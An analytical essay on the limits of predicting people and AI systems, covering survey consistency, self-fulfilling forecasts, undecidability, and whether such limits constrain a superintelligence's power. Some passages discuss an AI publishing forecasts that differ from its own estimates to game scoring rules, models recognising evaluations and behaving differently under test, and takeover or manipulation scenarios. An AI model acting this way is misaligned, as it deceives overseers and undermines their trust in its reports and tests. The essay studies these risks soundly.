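If someone answers the same question differently two weeks later, part of the answer may depend on mood, a misreading or a passing thought. Even a predictor that knew every lasting fact about the person would miss this part. Researchers can estimate its size by asking the question again, but most outcomes people try to predict can't be repeated this way. For example, researchers can't rerun a child's upbringing to see how much the child's grades would vary.

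Scores relative to self-consistency can be misleading, though, because giving everyone the most common answer would already score 75%. Claude's 72.8% is 92% of people's 79.5% self-consistency, which is about two thirds of the way from that baseline to matching people's own consistency.

People's own consistency isn't quite the ceiling either. Suppose that a woman says she trusts the press nine times out of ten when someone asks her. Two of her answers will match with probability

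0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Suppose a woman asked whether she trusts the press has a 90% chance of saying yes. A predictor that always guesses yes will be right 90% of the time. Even a perfect copy of her brain would do worse, matching her answer only 82% of the time, because its answers would vary by chance independently of hers.

If people's answers vary independently around fixed tendencies in this way, an average agreement of 79.5% means that knowing those tendencies would allow a maximum accuracy somewhere between 79.5% and about 89% (the square root of 0.795). The true range could be lower if some people remembered and repeated their first answers. Also knowing someone's mood at the time could make predictions more accurate.

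In two laboratory experiments, Binz and colleagues used the variation in people's choices to estimate a ceiling on how well those choices could be predicted. Their model, Centaur, beat that ceiling. The estimate treated each choice separately, whereas Centaur had access to what the person had just chosen.

The limit on how accurately people's answers can be predicted also tends to be lower over longer periods. For 108 of 131 survey questions, people were more consistent over two weeks than earlier researchers had estimated from surveys two years apart. Someone predicting a person's answer years ahead also has to predict how that person will change.

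### Averages, typical choices and single acts

The average behaviour of a large group is potentially the most predictable, because individual variations mostly cancel out. In a random sample of 1,052 people, chance typically moves the average answer by only about 0.025 standard deviations. Claude's simulated averages were wrong by 0.31 standard deviations when it had only demographic facts, and by 0.16 when it had interviews and surveys. An AGI could therefore improve a lot on present simulations, but much less on a good poll. Its main advantage would be answering questions that nobody has had time to ask real people.

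The same is true of the average effect of an experiment. In a 2024 preprint, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the effects measured in 70 American survey experiments. Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 in their five experiments, but the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large. One experiment had almost no effect on the real participants, while simulations based on demographic facts showed a clear effect. Such errors are systematic, so better models could correct them. A group's average is harder to predict years ahead, because events and social influence can move everyone in the same direction.

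Predictions of a person's typical choices have less room for improvement, but still a substantial amount. Claude predicted 72.8% of the survey answers correctly, and the highest achievable accuracy is probably between 80% and 89%. On questions with ordered answers, the correlation between Claude's answers and people's own was 0.74 after correcting for random variation in both. The simulations therefore captured only about 55% of the lasting differences between people, and an AGI with better information could capture some of the rest. The corrected correlation for personality was already 0.88, which leaves less room for improvement. Almost all of the possible improvement remains in the games played for money, and Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, such as how they use their computers, to what they say about themselves.

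The further ahead we try to predict a person's choices, the more those choices depend on events that haven't happened yet. In the Fragile Families results, the best score for predicting school grades was 0.19, where 1 is perfect. An AGI that interviewed every family well would probably score above 0.19, but nobody has measured the highest possible score, so we don't know whether it is 0.25 or 0.6.

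Nobody has measured the limit on how accurately single acts in everyday life can be predicted, such as whether a particular man will lose his temper at dinner tonight. If he does so about once a month, the chance on any one evening is about 3%. An AGI that knew he had slept badly and just received a large bill might estimate 20%, a much better prediction but still an uncertain one. During the dinner, his face and voice might signal an outburst several seconds in advance. Most of this improvement would come from watching him closely, and a less intelligent system with the same information might achieve much of it. If the outburst depends on chaotic activity in his brain, no amount of intelligence could predict its exact moment much earlier. He might also behave differently if he heard the prediction.

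## Logical limits on predicting another mind or oneself

A man who is told he is about to lose his temper may stay calm just to prove the prediction wrong, whereas a storm can't react to its forecast. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued that such reactions make some behaviour impossible to predict, even for a predictor that knows everything about the agent and never miscalculates. Most of their proofs are sound, but each depends on easily overlooked conditions, which determine whether the limit applies to people predicting an AGI, to an AGI predicting people, or to an AGI predicting itself and its equals.

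### An agent that does the opposite

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a contrarian who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option he takes. If a psychologist tells him that he will turn his head left, he turns it right, so no prediction the psychologist announces to him can come true.

Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help if the contrarian has all the psychologist's information and enough computing power to repeat the calculation. If the psychologist writes "left" on a card to show afterwards, the contrarian can work out what is on the card and do the opposite. If the psychologist allows for this and writes "right" instead, the contrarian can work that out too. Scriven concludes that the psychologist's information can't imply a true prediction.

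This doesn't refute determinism, because whatever the contrarian does still has causes, and the psychologist may be able to explain it afterwards. Scriven also points out that anyone could program a computer to be a contrarian, so the argument doesn't rely on anything special about humans.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that this argument tacitly assumes the psychologist and the contrarian can both finish their calculations before the deadline. They see no reason to believe this. To predict the contrarian, the psychologist has to work out what he will calculate, and he is calculating what she will calculate. If she has far more computing power, she can work out that he will run out of time, and what he will do then. If he has more, she runs out of time first and has to guess. For any predictor there could be a contrarian powerful enough to escape,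 but it doesn't follow that some contrarian could escape every possible predictor, since a more powerful predictor might still predict him.

An AGI predicting a person would probably have the advantage. To defy a secret prediction, the person would have to repeat the AGI's calculation before acting, which they would have no realistic chance of doing if the AGI thought much faster or knew things about them that they didn't. Their best defence would be to let a random device choose. Scriven suggests one based on quantum events, which would leave any predictor with no better than even odds between two options. An AGI trying to defy people's predictions could probably repeat their calculations, so it wouldn't need a random device.

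### Forecasts that stay true after publication

People react to forecasts, though most aren't contrarians. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that these reactions made economic forecasting impossible (described in *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). But in 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance.

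Suppose a candidate loses votes when the polls look good for her, because some supporters decide she doesn't need them. If pollsters forecast that she will get a share p of the vote, she gets 0.6 − 0.2p. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because she would then get 48%. But if they forecast 50%, she gets 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, as forecast.

A square graph shows why this works more generally. The forecast runs along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0 to 1. A line showing the result of each forecast has to go from the left edge to the right edge. If the line has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal that runs from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the result equals the forecast.

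Pollsters could find the right forecast by trial and error. Suppose they forecast 60% and the result is 48%. In the next similar election they forecast 48%, and the result is 50.4%. They then forecast 50.4%, and the result is 49.92%. Each result is five times closer to 50% than the last. This works only if people react weakly enough to the forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a similar condition for machine-learning models that developers retrain after each change in people's behaviour.

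Scriven objected that reactions sometimes do jump. Suppose 53% of voters support a candidate, but 5% of all voters back her only as a protest and will desert her if the forecast shows her winning. She then gets 48% if the forecast is above 50% and 53% if it is 50% or less, so no forecast is right.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing forecasts partly at random. Pollsters covering many elections like this one could toss a coin each time to choose between forecasting 50% and 51%. Their average forecast would be 50.5%, and so would the average result. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn to make well-calibrated forecasts without advance knowledge of how people will react. But this requires publishing many forecasts and recording the result after each, which isn't possible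 with a single war or financial crisis.

The right forecast can be hard to find even when it exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that forecasters using the 1954 approach would have to know how people react and how far they believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even for a well-behaved model of an economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. An AGI could probably learn how people react better than today's forecasters can, but people might give its forecasts more weight and so react to them more strongly.

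A forecast can also match the outcome and still be nearly useless. Suppose bank customers withdraw their money if they expect others to, and the chance of a bank run always equals the chance forecasters publish. A forecast of 0% then prevents the run, 100% causes it, and 50% leaves everyone as uncertain as possible, but all three are correct. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass demanding tests of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which improves forecasts of the world as it is, from steering, which changes the world so that it is easier to forecast.

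Standard scoring rules can reward a forecaster for influencing the outcome. Suppose that forecasting an event with probability p makes its actual probability 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 60% is correct, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. A forecast of 100% is wrong, because it raises the probability only to 80%, but its expected score is 0.20, and lower Brier scores are better. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that a forecaster gains points both for being accurate and for making the outcome more predictable. An AI system trained on such scores could learn to publish forecasts that differ from its own estimates.

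### Questions that no program can always answer

Nobody can write a checker that reads the code of any program and always reports correctly whether that program will ever sound an alarm. Suppose someone claims to have written one. A programmer can then write a program called Contrary, which runs the checker on Contrary's own code. If the checker outputs "yes", Contrary stops without sounding the alarm, and if it outputs "no", Contrary sounds the alarm, so the checker is wrong about Contrary either way.

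Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. Turing used the same kind of argument to prove that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it in every case. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) presents a theorem that, for any autonomous agent, at least one question about its future is undecidable. Azadi counts an agent as autonomous if it has internal states that don't depend only on its present surroundings, chooses actions partly by its own rules, and can both sense and change its environment. In the proof, the agent runs an arbitrary computer program, using its environment as memory. Predicting whether the agent will ever reach a certain state would then solve the halting problem.

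This proof has a gap because it shows only that someone could choose an agent's rules so that it can run arbitrary programs, not that every agent meeting the definition can. A robot vacuum cleaner that remembers which rooms it has cleaned seems to meet the definition, but it can't run arbitrary programs. The conclusion does hold for an agent that can run any program and has unlimited memory, which is essentially Turing's result. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources, and proves that questions about less powerful machines stay decidable. Azadi also denies that AI systems can be genuinely autonomous, although nothing in the definition excludes them.

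Undecidability rarely matters for predicting what an AGI will do next, because it disappears once the question has a time limit. To learn whether a program will sound an alarm within an hour, someone can run an exact copy on the same inputs for an hour. Undecidability also rules out only methods that must work for every program. Engineers can still answer the question for particular programs, and can design programs to make the answer obvious, for example by giving a program no access to an alarm.

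With a time limit, the diagonal argument depends on speed. Suppose a predictor takes one minute to predict what any program will do within two minutes on the same kind of computer. Contrary can spend the first minute running the predictor on itself and the second doing the opposite of what it predicts. But if the predictor runs on a computer 100 times faster and uses its full minute, Contrary would need 100 minutes to repeat the calculation, and the argument fails. Lewis and Richardson found the same with the human contrarian: the result depends on whether the predictor or the contrarian can calculate more before the deadline.

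### Two players who predict each other

Equally capable agents have no such advantage over each other. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) ask whether two perfectly rational players can learn to predict each other by watching each other's moves. In their example, Anna and Ben each choose heads or tails once a day. Anna wins if the choices match, and Ben wins if they differ.

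If the prize is always a dollar, each player can choose at random with equal chances. Neither can tell what the other will do next, but each knows the correct probability of each choice. Foster and Young then let the prize depend on the combination of choices, so it might be an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

If Anna is confident that Ben will play tails, she plays tails for certain. If Ben is a good predictor, he foresees this and plays heads, so Anna's prediction was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected value.

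Such a tie practically never happens. Suppose Ben would be indifferent between heads and tails only if Anna's chance of playing heads were 0.5172386… After ten days there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible records of the game, so Ben's prediction can take at most that many values. His tastes could lie anywhere on a continuous scale, so the probability that one of those values makes him exactly indifferent is zero. Ben and Anna therefore each play one side for certain, and at least one of them has predicted badly.

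This reasoning covers players who think only about today's prize. Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who plan ahead, however they learn. In games of pure conflict like this one, if the players' uncertainty about each other's payoffs is small, at least one never learns to predict the other. On a positive fraction of days, the predicted chance of a move differs substantially from the true chance.

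Greater intelligence wouldn't help the players predict each other, because they are already perfectly rational, so the theorem is good evidence that some uncertainty would remain between two AGIs. But it covers a narrow range of situations. Drivers choosing a side of the road, for example, want to make the same choice, so they benefit from being predictable and have no reason to randomise. The theorem also assumes that players learn about each other only from their moves, whereas two AI systems might be able to read each other's code.

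Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that even players in conflict will learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet in games like matching pennies. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster, 2008), all the players respond to a single public prediction, and their average behaviour approaches combinations of the game's equilibria. At an equilibrium, no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

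An outside observer may also find patterns that the players can't use. If both players respond to how often the other has played heads so far, those frequencies settle in the long run, even though the players keep mispredicting individual days. An AGI would find a person easier to predict than an equal, because people who try to choose at random tend to switch between heads and tails too often.

The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general limit on machines that predict each other. According to *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (Clech, 2026), it applies to any physical devices in the same universe, whatever the laws of physics are. In a simplified version, two machines each turn on a light for yes and leave it off for no. The first must predict whether the second's light will be on, and the second must predict whether the first's light will be off. The lights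 match if the first machine is right and differ if the second is right, so the machines can't both be right.

The two machines therefore can't both answer every question about each other, though one might be able to. The same holds for two AGIs. But the argument doesn't show how often they would fail, and they could both be right about nearly everything that matters to them.

### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

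People predicting an AGI also face the problem that it may think of things they can't. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this problem when he tried to write about minds more intelligent than his own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, pointed out that people can still predict a good deal about such minds. For example, someone who can't predict a much stronger chess player's moves can still predict that the player will probably win.

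If an amateur could predict every move a grandmaster would make, he could play those moves himself and would be just as strong. He can't, but he can predict that the grandmaster will beat him. In the Elo rating system, a player with a lead of d points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. As the gap widens, the weaker player finds the moves harder to predict and the result easier. Contributors to Arbital, a website about AI alignment, call this combination Vingean uncertainty.

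Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict the actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and would be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

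The proof excludes only perfect prediction of every decision, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than chance. A beginner who sees a grandmaster's queen captured can often predict that the grandmaster will recapture. The proof also equates predicting a decision with being able to make it, but someone with a copy of a chess program can predict its next move by running the copy, without getting any better at chess. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy is doing the predicting, but then the limit would apply only to people without such tools. Speed matters too, since a person who needed a year to work out a decision the system made in a minute wouldn't be as intelligent as the system.

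Several writers Yampolskiy quotes think people could also predict larger features of a world with superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and its values to largely determine what the world becomes. Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. The Arbital contributors imagine finding a huge alien machine. People could infer from its metal pipes and superconducting cables that something intelligent had built it to move materials and energy efficiently, even if nobody knew what it was for.

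But predicting that a superintelligence will achieve its goals is useful only to someone who knows those goals. In chess, the rules fix the goal. Yampolskiy notes that an AGI's developers might know its goal only vaguely, as with "make the world better", and most ways of reaching a goal have side effects that people wouldn't want. An observer who was wrong about the goal would confidently predict the wrong result. This uncertainty is epistemic, so better knowledge of the system could reduce it.

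Yampolskiy also concludes that AI can never be completely safe, which doesn't follow from his proof. People can sometimes know that a system won't do a particular thing without knowing what it will do instead, as with the program that has no access to an alarm.

The proof doesn't rule out a more intelligent agent predicting a less intelligent one, so it doesn't limit an AGI's ability to predict people. But the Arbital contributors point out that an AI less capable than people overall could still surprise them by searching among strategies that people rarely consider. People might occasionally surprise an AGI for the same reason.

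### Predicting oneself

An AGI predicting itself can't have more computing power than the system it is predicting. Scriven credits the philosopher Karl Popper with an extensive study of the limits that arise because a predicting computer is itself a physical system. Suppose a computer tries to predict its own state an hour from now in full detail. It will spend part of that hour making the prediction, so it would have to predict its own predicting, and so on without end.

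An agent that tries to predict its own decision by simulating every step of its deliberation will usually take at least as long as it would to decide, so it can't know the result much sooner. According to Clech, the physicist Seth Lloyd used arguments about computing time to explain why agents that make decisions have the impression of free will.

Rough self-prediction is much easier. Someone who has ordered coffee every morning for ten years can be fairly sure of ordering it tomorrow without simulating anything. An AGI could study records of its own behaviour, or run copies of itself in situations it expects to face. If a copy received the same inputs and random numbers, it would do the same thing. The AGI would remain uncertain mainly because it couldn't know those inputs in advance.

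Current language models may also have some knowledge of themselves that their past behaviour doesn't reveal. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues trained language models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether an answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even though the second had been trained on records of the first one's behaviour. The researchers couldn't get the same result on more complex tasks.

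An AGI that designed a more capable successor would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new system would do, much as the people who designed the AGI had to. The Arbital contributors call this requirement Vinge's Principle. Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff suggest that a designer might still inspect the new system's design and predict the consequences of running it.

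### Predicting AI systems from tests

Developers currently predict what an AI system will do largely by testing it, which works better for common behaviour than rare behaviour. If a model gives no harmful answers in 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in every million uses, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Erik Jones and colleagues tried to predict rare failures more directly in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer and tracked how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added questions. They could then extend the trend to forecast the worst cases among up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

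Such forecasts assume that the questions people ask in real use resemble the test questions, and that the model responds to both in the same way. Joe Needham and colleagues cast some doubt on this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), which found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

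A model that behaved differently whenever it recognised a test would make its developers' predictions wrong, much as Scriven's contrarian does, even if it had no wish to defy anyone. But it would need some clue that it was being tested. Developers could remove the clues by building tests from records of real use, although they can't safely do this for every dangerous situation they want to know about.

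## What limits on prediction imply for the power of an advanced AI

An agent's power depends partly on how well it can predict, because it has to choose actions that it expects to achieve its goals. But it can often achieve them without knowing in detail what will happen. This weakens the argument, made by some writers, that the limits on prediction would make even a superintelligence less powerful than people fear.

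### Tasks with low ceilings

Heninger and Johnson question the common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above humans, meaning that a superintelligence could far outdo people at almost everything. A task has little headroom if people already do it almost perfectly, or if it is so hard that nobody could ever do it well. They say the second kind of task has a low ceiling.

AI Impacts uses three games to illustrate how an AI's possible advantage over people depends on the task. Almost anyone can learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so no AI could do much better. In chess, people turned out to play well below the best possible level, and computers have beaten the best of them since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the ball's path for more than a few bounces. An AI could beat people at it only by reacting faster or by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table even better than professionals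 do.

The general argument is that being good at a task usually requires predicting the results of each choice. In a chaotic system no agent can do this beyond the prediction horizon, so extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller improvements. Heninger and Johnson apply the argument to an AI's dealings with people because they expect chaos in the brain to affect behaviour.

Limits on prediction may rule out some very long plans. AI Impacts describes a story people sometimes tell about a superintelligence whose makers only let it talk. The AI says something that makes a listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such arguments ridiculous because the chain would pass through something chaotic at several points, but it admits that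 few people's worries about AI depend on this story.

A superintelligence might also try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the real person the one that worked best. This method fails if nobody can simulate that person's brain accurately enough. Heninger and Johnson conclude that a superintelligence would find it harder to gain "precise, long-term control" over people. AI Impacts suggests comparing this conclusion with the most effective brainwashing people have inflicted on each other, but it had not made that comparison.

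### People also plan in a chaotic world

Critics reply that the argument applies equally well to people. Planning requires prediction, and the world is full of chaotic systems that limit how well people can predict, yet people have eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon. An agent can therefore be very powerful despite these limits, and the argument doesn't show that humans already plan nearly as well as the limits allow. To defeat people, a superintelligence would need to plan better than they do, which is much easier than predicting everything.

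This is a good reply to anyone who infers from chaos that a superintelligence couldn't be dangerous. Heninger and Johnson make a weaker claim. They say many tasks undoubtedly have ample headroom, and AI Impacts accepts that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. Their argument is a reason to expect less from a superintelligence that relies on detailed prediction, but it doesn't show how much less.

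### Correcting a plan as it unfolds

The tone-of-voice plan is fragile because the AI acts once and then can't intervene. Most successful plans allow adjustments along the way. A driver doesn't plan every turn of the steering wheel before leaving home, because she can see where the car is going and adjust.

Suppose an agent wants to keep an object on a set path, and any error in the object's position grows fivefold at every step, as on the simplified pinball table. The agent fails if the error exceeds 20 mm. One agent measures the starting position to within 0.001 mm, calculates everything in advance and never measures again. Another can measure only to within 0.1 mm, but measures again after every step and pushes the object back by the error it finds. If the pushes are exact, at most 0.1 mm of error remains after each one.

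| Step | Largest error with the fixed plan | Largest error with corrections, just before the push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 2 | 0.025 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 4 | 0.6 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 6 | 16 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 7 | 78 mm (failed) | 0.5 mm |
| 1,000 | – | 0.5 mm |

The fixed plan fails at the seventh step, while the agent with instruments a hundred times less precise can continue indefinitely. To make the fixed plan last 20 steps, an agent would need to know the starting position to within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ m, an eighth of the width of a proton.

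More accurate measurement still helps an agent that makes corrections, because it can check less often. An agent with measurement errors of 0.1 mm has to check at least every three steps, but one with errors the width of an atom could wait eleven. Checking often also reduces the force needed, since the error is at most 0.5 mm after one step but could be 12.5 mm after three. Speed, accuracy and strength can therefore partly substitute for one another.

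The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to predict can make it easier to control, since a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. *Limits of and to (artificial) Intelligence*, a forum post that argues for limits on what AI could achieve, concedes that someone who knew the state of such a system well enough could redirect it with little effort.

Some unstable systems can be controlled without measuring them or predicting any particular disturbance. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over at the slightest disturbance. But if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays upright and returns to that position after a small push. For a weight on a light 20 cm rod, with the pivot moving 1 cm either side of its midpoint, about 32 vibrations a second are enough. The same method can hold a double pendulum upright, although a double pendulum that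 swings freely is chaotic.

An agent can correct a plan only if it can see what is happening and act with enough force before the error gets too large. Some actions also can't be undone. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but that steering it would require new adjustments every day. Unlike a pinball, a person who discovers an AI's plan may also hide information from it, act unpredictably on purpose or switch it off.

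An AI's power over chaotic systems therefore depends a good deal on its continuing access to them. An AI that could send only one message would have to rely on prediction, but one that could watch events through cameras, talk to thousands of people every day and operate machines could correct its mistakes and would need to predict much less.

### Plans that need little prediction

A planner can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable details. For example, a roof keeps a house dry even if the builder can't predict which days it will rain.

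A plan with 20 steps that must all succeed, each of which works 90% of the time, has a 0.9²⁰ chance of success, or about 12%. A planner could instead try four simpler plans, each with a 40% chance. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, even though nobody can predict which one it will be. A superintelligence would presumably notice this, so a story in which its plan depends on a long chain of steps is a poor guide to what it would attempt.

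The failures might not be independent, however. If people discovered one of the plans, they might look for the others and stop them all.

### Persuasion without exact prediction

Experiments on persuasion provide some evidence about whether an AI has to predict individuals precisely to influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with expert human persuaders in almost 19,000 online conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

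Professional canvassers, who raise money for charities by talking to strangers, moved people's ratings 6.9 points further than a neutral conversation did. The AI systems moved them 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. Elite debaters remained 4.1 points behind the AI even after practising against it and seeing what it would have said at key moments.

The AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it could deliver. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the coached debaters did just as well. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

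An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested more directly how much knowing about a person helps to persuade them. In it, 19 language models talked to 76,977 people. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some also used details such as age and political party. This personalisation made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no version of it added more than a point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the average effect more, from 8.3 points to 10.6.

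These models didn't need anything like a simulation of the listener's brain to persuade people. They could also respond to what people wrote, which may have reduced how much they had to predict. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, though part of this advantage probably came from the extra information in a longer exchange.

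An AI can have a predictable effect on a large group even if it can't predict what any one member will do. In their last experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher after a conversation with the AI than after one with a canvasser. If that difference held for two groups of 10,000 people, the AI would produce about 600 more donors than the canvassers, and chance would typically change this figure by only about 70.

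A population can therefore be influenced even if its individual members are unpredictable. But the experiments fit Heninger and Johnson's argument better when it comes to lasting control over a particular person. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

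But most of these people had discussed each issue only once, typically for 14 minutes or less. An AI that people talked to every day might renew its influence before it faded, much as the agent in the example corrects errors before they grow. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, and the experiments don't show what AI could do when more than £1 is at stake. They also used paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people outside an experiment can stop reading.

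### The argument that AGI is impossible

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, draw a much stronger conclusion from the difficulty of modelling complex systems. They argue that nobody will ever build an AGI, or even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system. This, they say, would require a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves, and no such model is possible for a complex system such as the brain. They compare building an AGI to building a perpetual motion machine.

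Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that nobody knows how to make such a model with current mathematics. A proof of impossibility would have to exclude every future method, as Turing's proof about the halting problem does. Landgrebe and Smith rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary mathematical advance will not come, which Rapaport calls an appeal to authority. He also rejects the comparison with perpetual motion, because perpetual motion would break known laws of physics and Landgrebe and Smith have identified no law that an AGI would break.

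Rapaport's other main objection is that an AGI need not copy the brain. Two programs can sort the same list using different steps, and the difference would matter only to someone studying the first program's method. Similarly, an AGI would have to perform within the range of human ability but could use its own methods.

An advanced AI would not need a complete model of the world, since people manage without one. Rapaport thinks an incomplete model may even be necessary, because an agent that tried to consider everything would have too much information to act on.

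Landgrebe and Smith also argue, as Rapaport quotes them, that any approximate model of a complex system will diverge exponentially from reality. This matters for forecasting what a particular brain will do, but not for building something equally intelligent. A weather model stops matching the real weather after a couple of weeks but continues to produce realistic weather. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon diverge from the original and still think just as well.

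Chaos could increase the computing power needed to emulate a brain. Heninger and Johnson point out that the difficulty of brain emulation sets an upper limit on the difficulty of building AGI, since a working emulation would be an AGI. If neurons amplify tiny disturbances from inside the cell, simulating each neuron with a few variables might not be enough. AI Impacts lists estimates of the required computing power that range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ calculations a second, depending mostly on how much detail matters. It also reports that, as of 2023, nobody had produced a simulation of the worm *C. elegans* that behaved like the real one, although the worm has only 302 neurons and scientists had known their connections since 1986. This is a reason to doubt that brain emulation will arrive soon. But a higher upper limit doesn't make other routes to AGI harder, and developers of language models have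 not tried to emulate a brain.

The claims about language in Landgrebe and Smith's book are easier to test. According to Rapaport, they claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. In their second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep their core argument and now hold that it already applies to language models such as ChatGPT.

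The persuasion experiments challenge this view, because the AI systems outperformed experts in conversations where replies have to suit the listener. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a conversation of at most ten turns on a set topic is a narrow task. Even so, the systems acquired this ability without a predictive model of the human brain, so the premise that emulation is the only way to match human intelligence looks doubtful.

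### Detail that no general theory captures

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that machines can be intelligent but doubts that one could become vastly more capable than everyone else through a single discovery. In *Irreducible Detail*, he argues that the world is full of important detail that no simple theory can summarise, so anyone who wants to know it has to learn it piece by piece.

Hanson doubts that any general method could break all codes, because there are so many possible codes and ways to find weaknesses in them. A code breaker instead has to know many specific facts about particular codes. Financial markets are another example. A cheap, general way to predict the price of individual shares would be so profitable that few people could have it for long. What remains unpredicted usually costs more to work out than a trader could earn from it. Hanson makes similar points about inventions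 and about the species in an ecosystem.

He thinks intelligence is like this too. In his account, the human brain is clever mainly because it contains many powerful tools, each useful for some range of tasks, and good software improves by gaining such tools. If so, no project is likely to find a single idea that lets it quickly overtake the rest of the world.

One reader of the essay pointed out that Hanson's examples aren't all alike. In thermodynamics, learning the exact state of a system takes a fixed minimum of resources, and that limit would apply to a superintelligence too. In a market, the difficulty comes from competing traders, so a superintelligence might have an advantage as long as its rivals were weaker.

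Even if Hanson is right that intelligence consists of many separate tools, an AI might collect them quickly by working on thousands at once and copying each finished tool to every other system. Language models give some support to both sides. They had to learn an enormous amount of detail from human writing, as his view would suggest, but a fairly general training method was enough to extract it. His argument is better evidence against a sudden takeover by one small project than against AI eventually becoming far more capable than people.

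### How much predictable structure is left

The disagreement is about how many useful regularities people have not yet found, and a proof that some things are unpredictable can't settle it. A superintelligence could know and do much more than people if they have missed a great many, even if it never predicted anything chaotic. But if people have already found most of them, it would face the same unpredictability they do and gain little.

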